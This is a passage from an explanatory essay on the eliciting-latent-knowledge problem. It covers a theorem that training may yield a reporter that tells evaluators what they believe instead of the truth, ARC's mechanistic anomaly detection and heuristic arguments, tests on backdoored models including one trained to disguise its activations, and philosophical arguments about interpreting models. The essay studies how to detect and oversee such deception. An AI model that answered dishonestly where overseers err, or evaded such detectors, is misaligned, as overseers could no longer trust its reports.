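The same framework leads to a theorem about training in which an evaluator rewards the system for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that maximizes its reward will reproduce those mistakes.

The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that

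1. the evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training, and
2. the training method is indifferent between systems that answer optimally in every training situation, so that it may produce any of them.

Training may then produce an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would consider correct, as the human simulator does. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of naming the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a system that always tries to match the evaluator gets full reward. An indifferent method may therefore produce that system, which will answer dishonestly where the evaluator is mistaken. In the toy table, the first three rows are such a training set, and the bottom row is a case outside it.

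The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. If a method may produce any system that performs perfectly in training, and some of those systems are dishonest, then it may produce a dishonest one. The theorem doesn't show that this is likely. Nor does it cover methods that look inside the system, or that reliably favour honest reporters for some other reason, such as simplicity. Despite its title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore rules out only a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it is useful because it identifies the assumption a solution has to break.

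The framework also assumes that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that its subjective model contains the same variables as the true one. The second assumption removes a central difficulty of the original problem, which is that the predictor may have a variable for each point in space and none for the diamond. Friedl and colleagues explicitly leave this difficulty for later work, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's model of the world. But the assumption arguably strengthens a theorem about what can go wrong, because the theorem then shows that the human simulator remains a risk even if the translation problem is solved.

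It is less clear how to find the subjective model in a real network. An appendix on AI belief distinguishes theories that treat beliefs as internal representations from theories that treat them as patterns of behaviour, and doesn't choose between them. According to the appendix, robustly capable systems can be understood as representing the world, implicitly or explicitly. The theorem by Richens and Everitt supports this, but it determines a system's model only to the extent that the system is nearly optimal and its model nearly correct. It is therefore least informative about seriously mistaken beliefs, which are the ones that make an honest answer differ from a true one.

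### What the most probable answer leaves out

Suppose a system sees only the camera feed from the toy vault, and the screen shows a diamond. Its credence that the diamond is there should be 2/3, so the honest answer is "yes", as it would be with a credence of 0.51 or 0.999. If an inspection costs 1% of the diamond's value and would always recover a missing diamond, the owner should pay for one whenever the probability of a theft is above 1%. The inspection is worthwhile if the credence is 2/3 but not if it is 0.999, yet the owner gets the same answer in both cases. If 1,000 independent vaults all show a diamond, the system will answer "yes" 1,000 times, although it expects about 333 of the diamonds to be gone.

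Honest answers can even contradict each other. With a diamond on the screen, three situations are equally likely: a diamond alone, a diamond with a fake, and a fake alone. This gives the following answers:

| Question | Credence in "yes" | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there? | 2/3 | yes |
| Is there a fake? | 2/3 | yes |
| Is exactly one of them there? | 2/3 | yes |

The three answers can't all be true, although the credences behind them are coherent. Someone who tested the answers for coherence might wrongly conclude that the system had no consistent beliefs.

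Friedl and colleagues chose the most probable value because they consider assertions conceptually clearer than credences, and because language models normally make assertions. They acknowledge that a question about Y could also ask for a credence, an expected value, or a value that the system actually believes. In the last case, a system that needed a credence of 0.9 to believe anything would answer that it doesn't know whether the diamond is there. That answer would be better for the vault's owner than "yes", though the credence itself would be better still.

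Rewarding honest credences is no harder in principle than rewarding honest assertions. With one point for each correct answer, a system whose credence in "yes" is 2/3 has an expected score of 2/3 of a point for "yes" and 1/3 for "no", so it does best by naming the more probable value. (The appendix cites a proof that no scoring rule elicits the most probable value, but that result can't apply to yes-or-no questions.) Under the payment rule above, the same system's expected payment is about 0.78 dollars if it states 2/3 and 0.67 if it states 1. But both rewards depend on finding out whether the diamond was there, which the overseer can't do in the cases that matter, so the system would have to stay honest in those cases without being rewarded for it.

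Another difficulty is that a probability read from a network's activations may not be the network's own credence. The toy predictor's unit d is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't encode a degree of belief. If a probe trained on a noisy recording of that unit gives a probability of 2/3, the uncertainty is in the probe's estimate rather than in the predictor.

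## Knowledge defined through explanations of predictions

An overseer can't read a belief or a credence off a predictor without knowing which internal state holds it. Looking at explanations of the predictor's forecasts may avoid this requirement. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen in ordinary cases, something about its computation explains why. If it makes the same forecast for a new plan, the overseer can check whether the usual explanation still applies, without first determining what the predictor knows about the diamond.

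The idea began in 2021, when Christiano and colleagues proposed examining the "reasons" why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Consistency alone can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, but the reason for it might. The simulator's answers are consistent because a person's picture of the vault is coherent, while the translator's are consistent because the predictor's picture is coherent. This was the report's top candidate for a solution, and within a year the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on almost nothing else. Christiano described the new version in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A mechanistic anomaly is an input that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks ordinary.

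### The usual reason for a diamond on the screen

The method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the screen shows a diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Explain why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond in these cases.
3. When it forecasts a diamond for a new plan, test whether the same explanation covers this forecast.

Suppose the diamond's image usually stays the same from one frame to the next because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber matched the fake to the original. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the usual explanation, which depends on small disturbances not moving the atoms. The swap was a large disturbance that happened to leave the atoms in the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that if an action leaves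 the diamond on screen for the usual reason, we could reasonably define that action as not stealing it.

In the toy vault, let the trusted cases be 300 plans, 100 from each of the first three rows of the original table. The diamond is there in 200 of them, and the predictor forecasts a diamond in exactly those. Either unit can produce this forecast, so an explanation can include one or both paths:

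| Paths in the explanation | Trusted diamond forecasts covered | Covers the bottom row (diamond gone, fake up)? |
|---|---|---|
| d only | 200 of 200 | no |
| t only | 100 of 200 | yes |
| d and t | 200 of 200 | yes |

The overseer doesn't know which paths are good, but may be confident that tampering accounts for less than some small share ε of the trusted forecasts, say 1%. Any part of the full explanation that covers at least 99% of them could then be the complete set of good reasons. If any such part fails to cover a new forecast, the overseer treats the forecast as suspicious. In the bottom row, "d only" doesn't cover the forecast, so the overseer rejects the plan. When the diamond is there, both qualifying explanations cover the forecast, and the plan passes.

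A reporter trained on the same cases might have learned "d or t", but the test avoids that risk by using the least favourable explanation that fits those cases. The test also raises the alarm where, under criterion 7, the predictor would not count as knowing that the diamond is gone.

The test can fail if ε is too small or too large. If the trusted set accidentally includes ten tampered cases, "d only" covers 200 of 210 forecasts, or about 95%. It no longer qualifies at ε = 1%, so the test would accept tampering. But at ε = 50%, "t only" would qualify too, and the overseer would reject every plan that kept the diamond safe without a fake. False alarms can also occur at a small ε if a real predictor has many harmless mechanisms. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place and ε is one in a billion, an explanation can leave out any one of them, so the test treats each one like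 tampering. Christiano considers this kind of false alarm manageable.

### What counts as an explanation

The test needs an explanation that starts from the weights and the kinds of input the predictor receives, and shows why it often forecasts diamonds. Its developers trained it to match reality, which also explains the forecasts in one sense, but not in the sense the test requires. A proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove that diamonds stay put in a complicated learned simulation of physics.

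ARC therefore turned to heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation. The 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* tries to make this reasoning precise. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that this work would lead to a mathematical definition of mechanistic anomalies.

A small example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be fair coin flips. Let A hold if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and let B hold if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. How often do A and B hold together? Each has probability 1/4, so assuming independence gives 1/16. Someone then points out that A and B share x₂. This adds their covariance, which is also 1/16:

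P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A, B) = 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8

The new estimate is exactly right, since A and B both hold only when all three flips are 1. A heuristic estimate can move up or down each time someone notices another relation, whereas no further fact can change a proven result. Cumulant propagation is one method for making heuristic estimates about a whole network. It starts with the means, variances, covariances and higher-order correlations of the inputs, and estimates the same quantities for each layer in turn.

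Heuristic estimates can be more accurate than provable bounds. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports heuristic estimates for a small model that researchers had already analysed with proofs. These estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were.

Observing that something happens often doesn't explain it. Suppose a heuristic argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Someone who had sampled those 100 at random would estimate an average of 1. ARC thinks an estimate based on explanation should be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet connects these inputs to the others. Similarly, counting 200 diamond forecasts shows that they are common but doesn't show which unit produced them.

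The test also has to limit how finely an explanation can be divided. The explanation "The diamond is there, and the plan is not this one" covers every trusted forecast and fails on the new one, whatever the new plan is. Allowing such explanations would make the test reject everything. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* suggests starting from a single argument and considering only its parts. If that argument never mentions the particular plan, none of its parts would exclude it.

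### Gliders in the Game of Life

The same post applies the approach to a case where the observers lack the right concept. Scientists watch a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor registers a live cell on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would register one exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider. They do not know that it is a pattern of five live cells, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

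Suppose a model trained to reproduce the sensor readings works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and then applying the rules of the Game of Life. An argument that treats all cells as independent also treats the sensors as independent, so it can't explain why they fire in sequence. A better argument adds that a glider forms by chance with a probability of about 0.004% per cell and usually reaches the sensors without hitting anything. This puts the rate of the sequence at about 0.004%, which is less than half the true rate but 40 times the estimate from the first argument.

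The argument also yields a glider detector, which checks whether those five cells appeared in the model's grid and had a clear path for each new pair of readings. The scientists would not need to understand the explanation, which is essential for the method to work on a network with trillions of weights.

Other patterns can occasionally set off both sensors. Suppose an "acorn", a small pattern that spreads outwards, accounts for 0.01% of the correlation and gliders for the rest. If an explanation has to cover only 99.9%, it can leave acorns out, so the detector will not count an acorn as a glider. ARC first hoped that choosing the simplest explanation would exclude such cases. It still thought this worked better than other ways of favouring honest reporters, but did not think it would always work, and stopped focusing on it.

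### Good plans that work for unusual reasons

A glider gun, a machine that emits gliders, exposes a more serious problem. Its gliders are real, but the usual explanation includes how gliders form, which is by chance at the start. The detector would therefore reject them. The vault has the same problem, because the diamond can appear safe in three ways:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries, and a clever defence stops them.
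- A thief takes it and tampers with the sensors.

If the trusted cases include no attempted theft, a brilliant new defence is as unusual as tampering, and the overseer will reject both. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's forum version of the post, thought the typical important case is like this one. I find this objection convincing for a system meant to find plans people would not have thought of. Christiano replies in the post that an AI could still do a great deal through ordinary mechanisms, and that in some applications people could investigate whatever the test flags.

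He also sketches a possible fix, which uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. Whether nobody comes or a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. With tampering, the two readings have no such cause in common. The overseer would look for an explanation that covers

1. nearly all of the correlation between the sensors in the trusted cases,
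2. the camera's reading in the new case, and
3. the plate's reading in the new case.

A case is suspicious if some explanation covers each of the two new readings and the trusted correlation without also covering the agreement between the new readings. No explanation should do this after a successful defence. It would have to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe, to cover the separate readings, and the fact that a safe diamond affects both sensors, to cover the trusted correlation. Together these facts already explain the agreement. With tampering, an explanation can cover each false reading separately and leave out why they match. The idea amounts to identifying "the diamond is safe" as the latest common cause of the two readings. In 2022 ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. It also wasn't clear what "the correlation" means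 in a single case.

Surprisingly, under this way of fixing what a word refers to, an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, seeds and flavour occur together due to a copying machine rather than for the usual reason. A strawberry that a robot picked in a field should count, if the method can tell an unusual picker from an unusual fruit. ARC came to regard excluding the replica as correct. By the same standard, an AI asked to move a person across a room is not allowed to kill them and put a perfect copy on the other side.

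### Tests on real networks

Anomaly detectors already exist for trained networks, although they don't use heuristic arguments. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, returned to the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. They suspected that the earlier detector had relied partly on the name "Alice", so they used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained their detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested whether they could sort hard questions with other names.

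The task became harder on most question sets. One detector, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, had an average ranking score of 0.94 for a Mistral model but 0.79 for a Llama model. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. In the original problem with the names, a different name in the prompt changes how a model processes a question, but that isn't the difference the overseer cares about.

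Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) came closer to comparing reasons in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They made many small random changes to a model's weights and recorded how its loss changed on a new input and on trusted ones. The new input had no label, so they measured its loss against the model's own answer. If the losses rise and fall together, the inputs probably depend on the same mechanism. In the toy predictor, changing the weight on d affects the sum when only the diamond is present, and changing the weight on t affects it when only the fake is present. Independent changes to the two weights would produce no correlation between the two cases.

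They tested this on models with hidden triggers. On image models, their best method for judging inputs one at a time scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The score combines how many attacks a defence stops with how much it reduces accuracy. In one language model, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method had a ranking score of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best method that read activations. It also separated the cases perfectly in a model trained to disguise its activations.

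These are strong results, but a planted trigger is a much cleaner anomaly than a theft that a predictor predicts. For the image models, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score, which an overseer could not do in advance. The method also needs inputs on which people trust the model's mechanism as well as its answer. In a further experiment, photographs of house numbers formed separate groups from the ordinary inputs of a model trained on other kinds of image. Nothing was wrong with the photographs, so the reason was again unusual without being bad.

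Christiano had proposed more natural tests, such as determining why a character in a model's story answers a factual question wrongly. The model may not know the answer, or it may predict that the character wouldn't know it. A method that could reliably tell these cases apart would be better evidence for ELK than one that detects planted triggers.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

Since 2025, ARC's work has concentrated on finding good explanations in the first place. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments, and that the agenda then changed. The new goal is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs.

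Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone sampling at random would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, that makes this possible. With as much computing time as n runs of the network, an estimator that has the explanation should achieve

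squared error ≤ (variance of the output) / n

which is the expected squared error from n random samples. As stated, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the average. ARC's fix is to require good estimates across a range of randomly chosen questions about the network, which an explanation of limited size can't all answer in advance.

The clearest success so far is on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a method that estimates their average output without running them. For wide networks (those with many units per layer), it is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice. But according to AIcrowd, which runs machine learning contests, the methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that ARC and AIcrowd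 have started to improve the methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. For trained networks, ARC had reported only partial progress by late 2025, on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer.

ARC still intends to follow its original plan, which is to explain why a model's outputs look safe in training and flag any output that looks safe for a different reason. But the central step of this method is untested, because nobody has yet used a heuristic argument to explain why a real model predicts that a diamond will be visible.

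### Explanations that are hard to find or to use

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the search for sufficiently specific explanations as the plan's main technical risk. ARC hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that developers could build up an explanation while they train the network. Christiano, who leads ARC, thinks this is less than 50% likely. However, in the known examples where the search seems hopeless, training might not find the direct translator even with correct labels, which would make those cases a problem for any approach to ELK, not only this one.

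Even a good explanation may not help if nobody can efficiently tell which of two mechanisms is at work. ARC's example comes from testing whether a number N is prime. If it is, then for every whole number a,

aᴺ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by N

Fermat's test checks this for some choice of a. For N = 91 and a = 2, the remainder is 37 instead of 2, so 91 isn't prime. The number 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, as MIT lecture notes show. But some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a, the smallest being 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

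A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number, and these seem to be different reasons. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers, so "N is prime" explains about 99.95% of the numbers that pass for every a. An overseer could have this explanation and still be unable to tell whether it covers a new number, because that requires finding out whether the number is prime.

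In this case a quick check does exist. *Finding primes & proving primality*, an online guide, describes the fast and always correct test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in 2002. But mathematicians had to find it, and ARC wanted a procedure that would automatically turn Fermat's test, an explanation of why numbers pass it and a short piece of advice into a correct test. Without something like this, an overseer could know that a predictor has two reasons for forecasting a diamond but have no practical way to tell which applies tonight. It may also be that a diamond and a tampered camera are distinct mechanisms in the sense that matters, while primes and Carmichael numbers are not. Nobody in the discussion had found a precise way to make this distinction.

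The example also shows a problem with calling this knowledge, because a fact can be part of the best explanation of a program's output even if the program has nothing like a belief about that fact. A program that runs Fermat's test outputs "pass" for 97 because 97 is prime, but it never determines that 97 is prime. It also outputs "pass" for 561, which is composite.

### A definition, or a way to do without one

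One could still use the test to define belief. The predictor would believe the diamond is there if it forecasts a diamond and every acceptable explanation of the trusted forecasts also covers this forecast. Such a belief can be mistaken, because a predictor that misreads the plan and computes d = 1 still makes its forecast for the usual reason.

The definition also applies to the lookup table, which has a unit for each combination of inputs but no unit for the diamond. Four of these units produce all the diamond forecasts in the trusted cases. Other units produce them when the diamond is gone and the fake is up, so the test rejects those plans. The test would also reject a harmless combination that was missing from the trusted cases, because for a predictor that has learned no general rule, "the usual reason" means little more than that the same combination has occurred before.

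I think the approach is better understood as a way to avoid defining knowledge, at least for one kind of decision. An overseer who only has to accept or reject plans can reject any that look good for an unusual reason. The overseer would lose some good plans but would not have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. ARC acknowledges that an anomaly detector could be useful without solving ELK. When the detector flags a plan, the overseer still doesn't know whether someone has stolen the diamond, put up a fake or invented a better lock.

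It also doesn't work for questions that aren't tied to a familiar observation. An overseer might ask whether a thief is hiding somewhere the sensors don't reach, whether a new drug will cause harm in 20 years, or whether an unproved theorem is true. The predictor may have computed the answer, but the overseer has no trusted cases in which that fact regularly produced something on a screen, so there is no usual reason to compare with.

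## Arguments that there is no fact about what a model knows

When no familiar observation can serve as an answer, as when a thief is out of the sensors' range, the overseer has to interpret the predictor's internal states. Several arguments, most of them older than language models, conclude that no single interpretation is correct. If these arguments are right, an honest reporter would have nothing definite to report.

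### True under some interpretation

One argument comes from model theory, a branch of logic. An interpretation assigns an object to every name and a set of objects to every predicate, which makes each sentence true or false. Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even if everything people say were true, that would not settle what their words refer to. The Alignment Forum post that distinguishes three levels of ELK applies this idea to reporters, with parts of the predictor as the objects and the reporter's dictionary as the interpretation.

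Suppose the predictor keeps three records for a plan in which a robber carries off the diamond and leaves a fake. Here are three possible dictionaries:

| Expression | Intended | Shifted by one | Fitted to an onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | record 1 | record 2 | record 1 |
| "the fake" | record 2 | record 3 | record 2 |
| "the robber" | record 3 | record 1 | record 3 |
| "is in the vault" | true of 2 | true of 3 | true of 1 |
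| "is carrying" | 3 carries 1 | 1 carries 2 | true of nothing |

The shifted dictionary leaves the truth of every sentence unchanged, because all the entries moved together. "The robber is carrying the diamond" is still true, and "The diamond is in the vault" is still false. With 100 named records there are about 10¹⁵⁸ such dictionaries. The owner gets the same answers from all of them, so they do no harm. The last dictionary is dangerous because it makes an onlooker's mistaken answer, "The diamond is in the vault", true of the predictor's records.

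By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, although it may need more objects than a network has parts. The full argument then has three premises:

1. Training rewards the reporter only for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true.
2. For almost any consistent set of answers, some dictionary does this.
3. Nothing else makes one dictionary the right one.

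The first two premises are enough to show that training may produce the wrong dictionary. A reporter could predict the teacher's answer and then construct a dictionary under which that answer is true. Such a reporter would be a human simulator, even though it would technically be translating. This is a strong argument against relying on the teacher's answers alone.

The conclusion that there is no right dictionary also needs the third premise, which the post rejects. The post assumes that the predictor has an intended interpretation and proposes training reporters on the answers of experts who examine the network's internals. Causation is an obvious candidate for what fixes the interpretation, since unit d in the toy predictor depends on where the diamond is, whatever anyone calls the unit. Putnam replied that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted too. Critics, among them David Lewis, answered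 that the causal connection itself fixes the interpretation, not a sentence about it. That answer seems right for networks, because an experimenter can change the plan and observe how the unit responds.

Asking the teacher more questions has limited value. A dictionary that makes some sentences true also makes everything that logically follows from them true, so it passes any test made up of those consequences. Independent questions rule out accidental matches, but they can't distinguish two things with exactly the same structure. The post gives the example of an unlabeled model of the solar system, which someone might mistake for a model of the atom.

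### Rocks that run programs

Appealing to causal structure helps only if a system has one causal structure rather than all of them. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* recounts two well-known arguments against the idea that a system has only one. In 1988 Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. In 1992 John Searle argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor.

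We can choose the mapping after the fact. Suppose a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃ in three seconds. Let r₁ mean "reads the plan", r₂ mean "d = 0 and t = 1", and r₃ mean "forecasts a diamond on the screen". Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the same steps as the toy predictor in the row where the diamond is gone and the fake is up, so it seems to know that the diamond is gone. If we let r₂ mean "d = 1 and t = 0" instead, the rock seems to know that the diamond is there.

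*On implementing a computation* (Chalmers, 1994) requires a system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. The rock fails this requirement because it would have gone through the same states whatever the plan had been. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) concludes that Putnam's argument fails, though it shows the need for a better account of implementation.

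But we can also match what would have happened under other plans. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to define states freely, for instance as "this state or that one". Suppose someone attaches a clock and a four-position dial to the rock, with one position for each row of the toy table, and sets the dial to match the plan. We can let "d = 1" mean "the clock shows 2 and the dial is at the second or third position". The rock now has the right value of d for every plan, although the dial only records the input.

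Chalmers's full account rules this out by dividing a computation's state into components. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), the account requires the physical system to have suitable parts whose causal relations match those of the components. The toy predictor has separate parts for d and t, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. The dial is a single part, and turning it may change both.

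Shagrir objects that even this leaves some freedom, because one system may implement several automata at once. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, but OR if high means 0. Both readings fit all four combinations of inputs. This matters less for ELK, because the predictor's inputs already have meanings. If a unit's voltage is high exactly when the diamond is there, we know which reading to use.

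Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. A trace covers only what happened in one run. Bishop's conclusion might trouble someone who thinks consciousness depends on a single run, but a reporter has to work for many plans, so what the predictor would have computed for a different plan matters.

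*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes trivialist readings of the argument, on which implementation depends entirely on an interpreter, from other readings. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski expects the triviality arguments to fail once someone defines computation carefully. A commenter on that post wrote an undergraduate thesis on the problem and tentatively concluded that it has no solution.

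### Mapping any algorithm onto a network

Language models have something similar to the dial, because their activations generally identify the whole prompt. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed what follows for causal tests. In the method it examined, an experimenter transforms a layer's activations h with a reversible function φ and assigns some of the new coordinates to each step of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter then replaces one step's coordinates with those from another input, reverses φ, and lets the network continue. The algorithm fits if the network's outputs always match what the algorithm would give after the same change.

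They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
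5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

The lookup-table predictor, which has a unit for each combination of inputs but none for the diamond's final place, shows why. Consider two algorithms that make the same forecasts:

| Algorithm | Middle step | Forecasts a diamond on screen if |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the diamond | Is the diamond on the pedestal? | the diamond is there or a fake is up |
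| Tracks the onlooker | Would an onlooker report a diamond? | the onlooker would |

For either algorithm, the mapping can identify the input from the active unit and compute the middle step itself. When the experimenter changes that step, the mapping switches on a different unit that gives the forecast the algorithm requires. Both algorithms therefore fit perfectly, so with unrestricted mappings the causal test can't determine whether the predictor tracks the diamond or the onlooker, which is the distinction ELK depends on.

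Sutter and colleagues tested small reversible networks as mappings. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and has one give something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm they fitted to the models identifies the giver as its middle step. Of the Pythia language models they tested, those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, and those with 31 and 70 million did not. The algorithm could be fitted to all of them, and it fitted perfectly even when the models had random weights. A random network can't have computed who is giving, so the mapping must have computed it.

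A second task asks whether two pairs of objects are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. On this task, the most complex mappings matched the algorithm more than 80% of the time in a randomly initialized network. But for an algorithm whose middle step only copies the first object, every type of mapping matched only about 50% of the time. Further experiments suggested that the mappings were too small, so a mapping that exists in theory may still be hard to learn.

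Restricting mappings to linear ones gives more sensible results. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings fitted better roughly as the model itself improved during training, while an eight-layer mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. The dilemma in their title is that linear mappings may miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted mappings can find anything in any network.

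The theorem shows conclusively that we can't infer that a network uses an algorithm just because some mapping fits, but it is much weaker evidence that networks have no definite algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compare the mappings in their proof to extreme overfitting, and a mapping they tested failed on names that were not in its training data. However, mappings in their main experiments did work on new data of the same kind, and the researchers leave open why.

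Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits under some mapping, but argue that not every such claim is explanatory. A good explanation should predict behavior in new cases and the effects of further learning. For example, a child who uses a general rule for sameness to tell whether two faces match should also be able to tell whether two arrows, each pointing up or down, match. They cite work in which linear mappings helped predict whether a model could still compare prices when the currency changed. A mapping that depends on particular names does not help make such predictions.

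### Beliefs as useful patterns

Suppose there were no hidden dictionary or algorithm to find. A model might still have beliefs in the sense that ascribing them is a good way to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this view, which is a form of interpretivism, and accepted that two ascriptions could disagree without any deeper fact to decide between them. As an argument about a model's belief in some statement p, it goes like this:

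1. A model believes p if the most useful scheme for predicting it ascribes that belief.
2. Two schemes may be equally useful and disagree about p.
3. No further fact breaks the tie.

For example, suppose a unit matches the diamond's presence on 999 of 1,000 plans, but is 1 on plan 417 even though the diamond is gone. Under one scheme, the unit represents "the diamond is there" and is wrong once. Under a rival scheme, it represents "the diamond is there, or this is plan 417" and is never wrong. Both schemes predict the same forecasts.

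Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one algorithm fits a network except for a single error and a slightly different algorithm fits perfectly. They conclude that an internal state can be mistaken only if we may sometimes prefer the less accurate fit. ELK has the same requirement. If the rival scheme were just as good, the predictor would never be wrong, and a reporter that output "the diamond is there" for plan 417 would be mistranslating rather than passing on the predictor's mistake.

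The tie is easy to break here because the first scheme is simpler and makes a definite prediction for plan 1,001, while the rival's author could equally have added any other exception. If later parts of the network correct the unit's value on plan 417, that is also evidence that the value was a mistake. Philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations would reject the first premise, since two models can behave alike for different reasons.

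Interpretivism is hardest to answer when neither scheme is simpler and the two differ only in situations nobody has tested. It may then be right to test more situations, including interventions that no ordinary input would produce. If the schemes are still tied after all these tests, they agree about everything the model would do, so it is hard to see what the overseer loses by not choosing between them.

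### One agent judging another

Demski's post approaches interpretation through truth. Philosophers often imagine a radical interpreter, who knows every physical fact and has to work out what a speaker means. Demski finds this thought experiment useful but often too simple, because any account of what the interpreter sees already assumes some description of reality. He replaces the interpreter with an ordinary agent, Alice, who judges whether Bob's beliefs are true by comparing them with her own. If she judges wrongly, the error is in her beliefs about the world.

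Alice and Bob need a shared language to compare beliefs. If they face different ways, "left" means different things to them, while "west" does not. In ELK, the reporter has to translate the predictor's private description into the human one.

Demski once thought that the correct translation would match causal structures, so that changing the air pressure in a model of a hurricane would have effects like those in a real one. But this fails when a system reasons from evidence. For example, a predictor that infers last night's theft from this morning's footage computes the cause after the effect, so its causal structure doesn't match the world's.

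He therefore also considers translation by probability. The human has a joint probability distribution over the world and the predictor's computation, and the translation of an internal state is the probability of each human-readable event given that state. Suppose unit u matches the diamond's presence on 98% of plans, whether or not the diamond is there, and is now 1. If an overseer gives the diamond a prior probability of 1/2, then

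P(diamond there | u = 1) = 0.98

For a more suspicious overseer, whose prior is 0.1, it is

0.1 × 0.98 / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.84

The same state therefore has different translations for different overseers. This relativity is mild, because the overseers agree on what the unit correlates with and in which direction, so an interpreter can't give the state whatever meaning they like.

Demski acknowledges two larger difficulties. First, the human distribution must already include the unfamiliar ways the world might be and specify what "diamond" would mean in each, which is most of the translation problem. Second, a human who reasoned perfectly would draw conclusions from the predictor's state that the predictor never drew. A commenter adds that Alice and Bob could agree and both be wrong, though this matters less for ELK if its target is belief.

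### Limits on the mapping

All these arguments depend on freedom in choosing a mapping, so the natural reply is to limit that freedom, for example by requiring the mapping to be simple. The dictionary fitted to an onlooker has to compute what the onlooker would say, and a mapping that runs an algorithm in place of a random network has to contain most of that algorithm. Counting the bits needed to describe the mapping, as with probes, penalizes this extra computation. The count gives no exact cut-off, and it depends partly on the language used to write the description.

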